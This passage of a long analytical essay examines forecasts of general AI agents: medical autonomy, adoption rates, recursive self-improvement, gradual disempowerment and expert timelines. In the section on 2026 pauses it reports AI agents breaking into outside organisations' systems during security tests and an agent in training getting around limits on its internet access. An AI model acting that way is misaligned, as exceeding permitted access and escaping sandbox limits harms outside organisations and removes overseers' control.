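| 2. Single test | Reads an eye scan and gives a diagnosis | The agent, for one disease |
| 3. Adviser | Answers almost any medical question | A doctor or the patient |
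| 4. Routine authority | Renews prescriptions from a fixed list | The agent, within the list |
| 5. General authority | Orders tests, diagnoses, treats and refers | The agent, across most of medicine |

The first four steps already exist. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects eye damage from diabetes without a doctor reading the scan. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught 87% of those with the disease and cleared 91% of those without it. General chatbots are at step 3. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, about 12% of US doctors in a 2024 survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which a system made by the company Doctronic renews common prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

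In medicine, autonomy and generality have developed separately. IDx-DR has the authority to act autonomously, but only on an extremely narrow task. General chatbots lack that authority, and nobody seems to have approved a medical agent that is both general and autonomous.

One reason is the amount of evidence required. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an agent makes a harmful mistake in less than a share p of cases. If the agent makes no such mistake in n test cases, n has to be large enough that:

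$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

Even if all 250 prescription renewals reviewed for a class of drug were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a mistake. The developer of an eye test has to do this once, but a general agent that handles a thousand kinds of case would need 30 million error-free cases if the regulator examined each kind separately. Task-by-task approval therefore strongly favours narrow agents.

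Regulators license a doctor after exams and some years of supervised work, and assume that her competence carries over to cases she hasn't seen. A similar licence for agents would remove much of the advantage that narrow agents have. But the assumption is less safe for agents, because their abilities are more uneven than a doctor's. It would be safer to let a general agent propose treatments while doctors decide. If hospitals recorded a million such cases a month, they would have 30 million in two and a half years.

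Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to keep doctors from handing their decisions over to AI. Employment figures so far show no sign that doctors have done so. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson noted that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed especially easy to automate.

### How quickly firms are taking up AI

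Estimates of adoption depend heavily on what people count. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The question stayed the same, so the rise is probably real. But a firm counts as a user whether one clerk occasionally asks a chatbot for help or agents run its whole accounts department.

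If that share keeps rising by 6 percentage points a year, half of US firms will be using AI in early 2031. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. On that curve, half of firms would be using AI around the end of 2029.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figures are based on respondents' impressions of their own companies, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so the increase may be somewhat overstated.

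The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at output instead of opinions. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes a share s of the effort behind a release, and AI makes only that part 2.8 times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

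$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8}$$

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. In that case, even an agent that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and ship it. Another explanation is that programmers wrote more code that wasn't worth releasing, which would fit the disappointing downloads.

Bottlenecks that slow adoption can also give companies a reason to make agents more general. Genewein and colleagues point out that tasks that still require people become more of a constraint on the economy, which increases the pressure to automate them. Once code is easy to produce, for example, an agent that can review it or work out what customers want becomes more valuable than one that writes more of it.

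The maintainers of curl, a small program used in many devices, have met such a bottleneck. *Forget six fingers. AI's bigger story is quantity*, a fund manager's opinion piece in The Business Times, reports that they stopped paying rewards for bug reports after a flood of poor AI submissions. AI-assisted reports are now largely accurate, but there are far too many.

### How far does the comparison with electricity hold?

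Those who expect slow change often cite the electrification of factories. Many early owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Productivity rose sharply only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. The economic historian Paul David dated the large gains to the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. The IMF (2025) draws the same lesson from steam, which brought gains only after 1830, and from computers, which required firms to reorganize their administration.

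AI differs from electric motors in several ways that would make its adoption faster. An agent can write the software and procedures that a firm needs to use it, whereas a motor couldn't redesign a factory. An AI company can also give all its customers a new model on the same day, without the wait for each factory owner to buy motors and wiring.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the second point but distinguish access from use. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, less than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 later began choosing the model automatically, which greatly increased the use of reasoning models. That single design change removed the barrier, so not every barrier to adoption takes decades to remove.

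In other ways, AI could spread more slowly than electricity did. A factory owner in 1910 could move a lathe without asking anyone, while a hospital needs approval for many changes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

### Could research inside the laboratories outrun adoption?

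An AI company can skip many of these delays when it uses agents for its own research. It needs no licence to let them run experiments, it already has the data, and its staff know how to use the product. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defines an intelligence explosion similarly, as each generation of AI developing the next one faster than before.

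Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. A very capable agent would still have to wait for drug trials, building permits and court dates. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow *effects* even if abilities keep improving rapidly. A company could build a general agent in 2030 and most hospitals could still be working out how to use it in 2045, without either side being badly wrong. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two sides, shows that they still disagree about what automating AI research would do. The AI Futures side expects progress to accelerate rapidly around that point.

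Their real disagreement is over whether *building* a general agent requires feedback from deployment. For coding and mathematics, a company can get most of the feedback internally, and METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that this internal feedback matters. The case for needing outside experience is much stronger in medicine, law and management. An agent developed only in a laboratory would probably be strong at AI research and weaker elsewhere, unless its skills transferred unusually well.

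The AI Futures Project also doubts that institutions are as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor assume. It describes how a major social network released an untested update to its chatbot, which posted abuse for hours, and millions of people went on trusting it afterwards. This is good evidence that fear of mistakes does not always delay adoption. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption mainly for tasks with serious consequences, and mistakes in answering questions on social media are much less serious than mistakes in prescribing drugs.

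### Institutions as a source of intelligence

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas think that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the economy, but the accounting system could do things he couldn't. They expect AI to develop similarly, through billions of people and agents working together rather than through one enormous mind.

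Part of their evidence comes from single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates in which different perspectives question and check each other, although nobody trained the models to do so. When the researchers strengthened these debates, they found that the debates contributed to the models' accuracy on hard problems.

They therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. A court works because "judge" and "attorney" are roles with known duties, whoever fills them. In the same way, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and the two systems would have different duties and values.

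The scribe and the judge, however, were general agents before they took their roles. Institutions helped them do more, but didn't have to supply common sense or the ability to learn a new job. The debates inside reasoning models also fit the opposing view quite well, since they show one model doing the work of a group. An auditor that is a copy of the system it audits may overlook the same discrimination. The proposal works best if the auditing agency builds or trains its own system, which few agencies can currently afford.

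### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose leverage over economies and governments even if every AI agent does exactly what its owner wants. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes and military service can't ignore them for long, and a company has to keep its workers reasonably content. If agents take over most of this work, people lose that leverage. Competition makes it hard for any one firm or country to hold back from using agents.

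Enough narrow agents could have the same effect as a general one. They could also change what developers build. If agents choose most suppliers, for example, companies will design their products to appeal to agents.

The most reassuring reply is that political power doesn't depend only on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners live in countries that still need workers, many of whom expect to retire. Narayanan and Kapoor reply instead that more and more jobs will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Businesses would have less reason to keep people in those roles as agents became more reliable. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat people keeping meaningful agency as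 a prerequisite for benefiting from AI at all, so they would want governments to protect it deliberately.

### The pauses and laws of 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, although in February it had dropped its promise to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

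In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though a successor came out about a month after the planned date.

These pauses delayed the companies only slightly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, two weeks of progress lengthens them by only about 9%. The pauses may matter more because they affected reinforcement learning with tools, the stage that teaches models to carry out long tasks. Safety rules can also make the public agent narrower than the model behind it. GPT-6 Astra's public version, for example, refuses advanced cybersecurity requests that OpenAI allows a small group of testers to make.

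The incidents also increased interest in outside audits. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor but has no legal force. An auditor also can't vouch for much if the company chooses what readers may see, as Anthropic did with METR's study.

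The main state laws came before the incidents, so the incidents can't have caused them. California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, completed in the spring, requires developers to register from November 2026 and takes full effect in January 2027. By contrast, the European Union in July postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. None of these laws forbids building a general agent.

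Some people want governments to go further. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

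Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to restricting what companies may release. They concede that attackers can use a new ability at once, without waiting for organisations to adopt it. But they argue that limits on nuclear weapons worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no similar physical constraint. Because rivals can match the leading models within months, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences.

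They are probably right about abilities that someone has already demonstrated, since the computing power needed to reproduce them falls quickly, but they are less convincing about the first general agent. If training it takes millions of chips and several gigawatts of power, a government could find the data centre fairly easily. It would have less to look for if general agents turned out to need a new idea that works on small machines.

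## How should a forecast count breakthroughs that have not yet been made?

If general agents need an idea that nobody has had yet, any forecast of their arrival includes a guess about when someone will have it. Some forecasters extend a trend and assume that researchers will keep finding the ideas needed to sustain it. Others list the missing abilities and try to estimate when each will be achieved. A few ask how often breakthroughs of the required size have occurred in the past.

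### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies mostly on trends. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

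$$\text{months to wait} = d \times \log_2 \frac{U - 1}{u - 1}$$

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 for d. That makes the wait about 21 months, ending in May 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.2, the wait is a year longer.

The formula counts new ideas as part of the trend, with no separate term for those still missing, because researchers found enough of them in the past to sustain it. This is reasonable for abilities that the trend measures. But the uplift programmers get from AI could rise tenfold while agents still learned nothing lasting from their work, so the trend can't show when agents will start to learn that way.

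The forecasters adjust by hand for what their models leave out. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". Kokotajlo became more confident because extrapolations of uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave him similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

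### Dating each missing ability

*An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI*, a forum post by shash42 (2025), rejects smooth extrapolation. In shash42's view, the field advances by overcoming one obstacle at a time, and a jump in benchmark scores is little help in predicting when the next one will be overcome. shash42 therefore counts down the abilities that models still lack. This helps researchers decide what to work on, but it doesn't produce dates, and shash42 accepts that it is hard to predict when people will learn how to teach a model a given ability.

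Demis Hassabis's forecasts show that a predicted date for AGI can be only loosely connected to a list of the breakthroughs still needed. According to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years away in October. In April he was still listing continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. His date moved several years closer while his list hardly changed, so he can't have calculated the date from the list. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to the trend of progress in agents. He has also said that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention.

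### Alexander's waiting-time argument

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander uses the history of past advances to answer people who say that language models can never become AGI, and that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. He grants the need for a new paradigm but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow.

He starts by asking how new the paradigm would have to be. He traces today's models through neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with transformers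 and language models. The missing advance should then be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. A formula for this is:

$$P(\text{no advance in the next } s \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{t + s}$$

The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Such a moment has an even chance of falling in the first half of the gap, when more time remains than has passed, and a 25% chance of falling in the last quarter, when the remaining wait is at most a third of the time that has passed. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for something comparable is nine years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. For deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance of about five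 years or less.

Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will take about three to five years. He considers the formula an upper bound on the wait. Good ideas may get harder to find, but fields gain researchers as they grow, and AI research has gained them unusually fast.

He also argues that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he says, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress would resume. He concludes that extending the current trend is the best way to forecast AI even if language models never become AGI.

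The formula also has a long tail that he mentions only briefly. With t at nine years, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. These odds don't weaken his case against complacency, but they make the argument a poor basis for confidence in an early date.

### Which advance starts the clock?

The result depends heavily on the choice of starting event.

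| Last comparable advance | Years since | Median wait | Chance of another within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 2 years | 60% |
| Chatbots trained on feedback, 2022 | 4 | 4 years | 43% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 9 years | 25% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16 years | 16% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 59 years | 5% |

Alexander chooses his starting events by asking what the critics object to, which is better than choosing by date. But each row uses only one past advance. If n advances have occurred in T years, counting the one that starts the period, the formula becomes:

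$$P(\text{no advance in the next } s \text{ years}) = \left(\frac{T}{T+s}\right)^{n}$$

Counting deep learning and the transformer gives two advances in 16 years, which implies a 29% chance of another within three years and a median wait of 6.6 years. Adding the perceptron gives three advances in 59 years, which lowers the chance to 14% and raises the median wait to about 15 years. Alexander's 25% is between the 14% and 29% estimates.

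People are also slow to recognise important advances. The transformer's inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate, and its wider importance became clear only over the next few years. A comparable idea from 2024 might still look minor, so the wait could be shorter than the formula suggests.

### Would the next advance be the right one?

The formula estimates the wait for any big advance, but a general agent may need a particular one. For example, the next paradigm might make models ten times cheaper but still unable to learn on the job. If only a fraction q of big advances would supply the missing ability, the chance of no suitable advance is t/(t + qs). If q is one half, the chance of a suitable advance within three years falls from 25% to 14%, and the median wait doubles to 18 years.

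An advance also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. The quick spread of reasoning training supports him. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and about a year later every major general-purpose model used the method. A one-year delay lowers the chance of a usable advance within three years from 25% to 18%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 10%.

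Reasoning training spread quickly partly because developers could add it to existing models. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted that continual learning would be as easy to add. They cited an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes that a system trained to imitate can't later become a real continual learner, and one reader added that nobody can predict how long it will take to overcome this. Another reader replied that models have long been trained in ways other than imitation, and that companies would try harder if scaling stopped producing gains. If Byrnes is right, the new system might need its own pretraining and perhaps years of experience, and the data centres built for language models would speed up only part of that work.

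### If two breakthroughs are needed

Hassabis has said that AGI may take "one or two" more breakthroughs, and whether it is one or two matters a lot to a forecast. Suppose a general agent needs both continual learning and a better world model, and each has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. The chance of getting both in that time depends on how the two are related.

| Relationship | Chance of both within 3 years |
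|---|---|
| Independent | 6% |
| Both have a 45% chance if research goes well and 5% if it goes badly, with even odds of each | 10% |
| Once researchers have one, they have a 50% chance of the other | 13% |
| One discovery supplies both | 25% |

Treating the two breakthroughs as independent is probably too pessimistic, because the same companies and researchers are working on both problems with the same computers. Sutton's OaK design is an attempt to solve them together. But it would be just as wrong to assume that one discovery will solve both.

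Alexander's formula also gives a 6% chance of at least two transformer-sized advances within three years. The median wait for two is about 22 years, compared with nine for one. Someone who thinks AGI requires two can therefore accept all of his reasoning and still expect it in the late 2040s.

### Why long lists of requirements mislead

Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast far too low. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten events that they thought had to happen for transformative AGI by 2043, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a war that would derail progress. They gave each event a probability of at least 16%, and most at least 60%, but the product was 0.4%.

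The arithmetic is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier events have happened. People find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. If researchers have already solved the first five problems, research has gone very well, so the sixth should get much better odds than it would today.

Long lists of required breakthroughs also tend to leave out workarounds. Suppose a forecaster names six missing abilities and gives each a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. Multiplying these gives a 1.6% chance of getting all six. If each unsolved ability also has a 50% chance of a good enough workaround, the chance for each rises to 75% and the chance for all six to 18%. Workarounds are common in practice. For example, agents already get much of the benefit of lasting memory by keeping notes, a workaround that someone listing requirements in 2019 could easily have missed.

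There may also be several routes to a general agent. Suppose improving language models has a 20% chance of producing one by some date without any breakthrough, a route that needs two breakthroughs has a 6% chance, and an entirely new design has a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.80 × 0.94 × 0.90), or about 32%, but a forecaster who considered only the route with two breakthroughs would report 6%.

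### Can AI supply the missing ideas?

All these estimates assume that people will make the breakthroughs at something like the historical rate. AI could change that rate. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. An agent can also lead work that requires no original ideas, such as a routine software upgrade.

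In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic's finding that its pace had not doubled was therefore marginal, and is now out of date.

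METR's later estimate of roughly double speed, or 1.9 times on Anthropic's capability index, also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam suggests this is because much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

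The 1.4 estimate makes the result much less surprising. If AI caused 80% of the gain, as METR guesses, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast under the 1.9 estimate but only 1.3 times as fast under the 1.4 estimate. The lower speed-up is close to what the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, which Mowshowitz gives in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as 1.15 to 1.3 times.

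Reports from Anthropic's employees suggest that AI has a much larger effect on their work than on the models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are even roughly right, something other than their labour is now limiting progress, perhaps computing power for experiments or the choice of which experiments to run.

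Researchers call skill at that choice "research taste", and the AI Futures Project treats it as a main remaining limit on automated research. The evidence is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites in the August update, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste problems whose answers a computer can check. But Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second test on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since July.

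The best evidence that AI can contribute deep ideas comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, it is hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But an agent can use a proof checker to find out at once whether a step works, while a new learning method may look useless until someone tries it in a large and expensive model, and the problem it solves may not be precisely defined. For now, AI probably shortens the wait for such a method mainly by letting people test more of their own ideas.

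### How strong would the feedback be?

If better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Suppose a new generation takes six months to develop and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The total is 6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … months, which never exceeds 30, so on paper infinitely many generations would arrive in that time.

Real generations of AI systems take time to train and test. If each takes at least two months, there can be at most six a year, and progress would be extremely fast but would not run away to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, shows that runaway growth requires the time per generation to fall rapidly towards zero, and that it is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which would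 still be enough to make most forecasts wrong.

Naam doubts that much feedback is visible yet, because the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably has grown so slowly. Reliable task length is a fair test of whether agents could take over research, but a weaker test of whether they speed it up, because an agent that often fails can still help a researcher a lot. Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models whose details outsiders can't examine.

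### The published forecasts

METR's findings changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it had to use one without the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

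In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave AI less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. They have since made several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of a superhuman researcher between early or mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of these start from the same company's data, so they aren't independent confirmation. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

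Some recent reports give a much later date for Kokotajlo's forecast. Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published in October 2026, repeats a January figure that was out of date by April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) shows that by then Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his median for top-expert-dominating AI had become about a year and a half earlier.

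The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

| Forecast | Milestone | Result | Condition |
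|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

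The experts forecast a 50% chance that AGI comes by 2050, on the condition that it comes at all. Given an 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, so without the condition the experts' median is later than 2050.

### How much of the gap comes from missing breakthroughs?

The definitions explain little of the gap of more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project gives the earlier date even though its milestone is arguably harder, since matching top experts is a higher standard than beating a 90th-percentile professional. The institute also requires AI to succeed in *every* such occupation and a panel to agree that it has, which would make its date later, but probably not by decades.

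Timing explains a bit more of the gap, since the institute surveyed people in April and May, before METR's report. But Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI that spring was about 2033, still about 17 years earlier than the experts'. Assuming that nobody slows development might account for only a few more years, unless the experts expected very strict regulation.

Most of the gap must therefore come from different expectations about technical progress. Neither group published a separate estimate for missing breakthroughs, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap comes from disagreement about them. The waiting-time formula shows only that such disagreement could be large enough to explain it. A person who accepted the current trends but thought AGI needed two more transformer-sized advances would get a median of about 2048, close to the institute's figures. Disagreement about whether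 AI will speed up its own development could produce a similar gap.

Faster forecasts have tended to be more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The AI Futures Project's own 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

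This record is a good reason to distrust the slowest forecasts of benchmark scores, but 18 months is too short to test a claim about breakthroughs that might take 20 years. Forecasters could make their disagreement much easier to test if each published two dates for AGI, one assuming that someone solves continual learning by 2028 and one assuming that nobody does. A forecaster whose two dates were close together would not be treating continual learning as a requirement.
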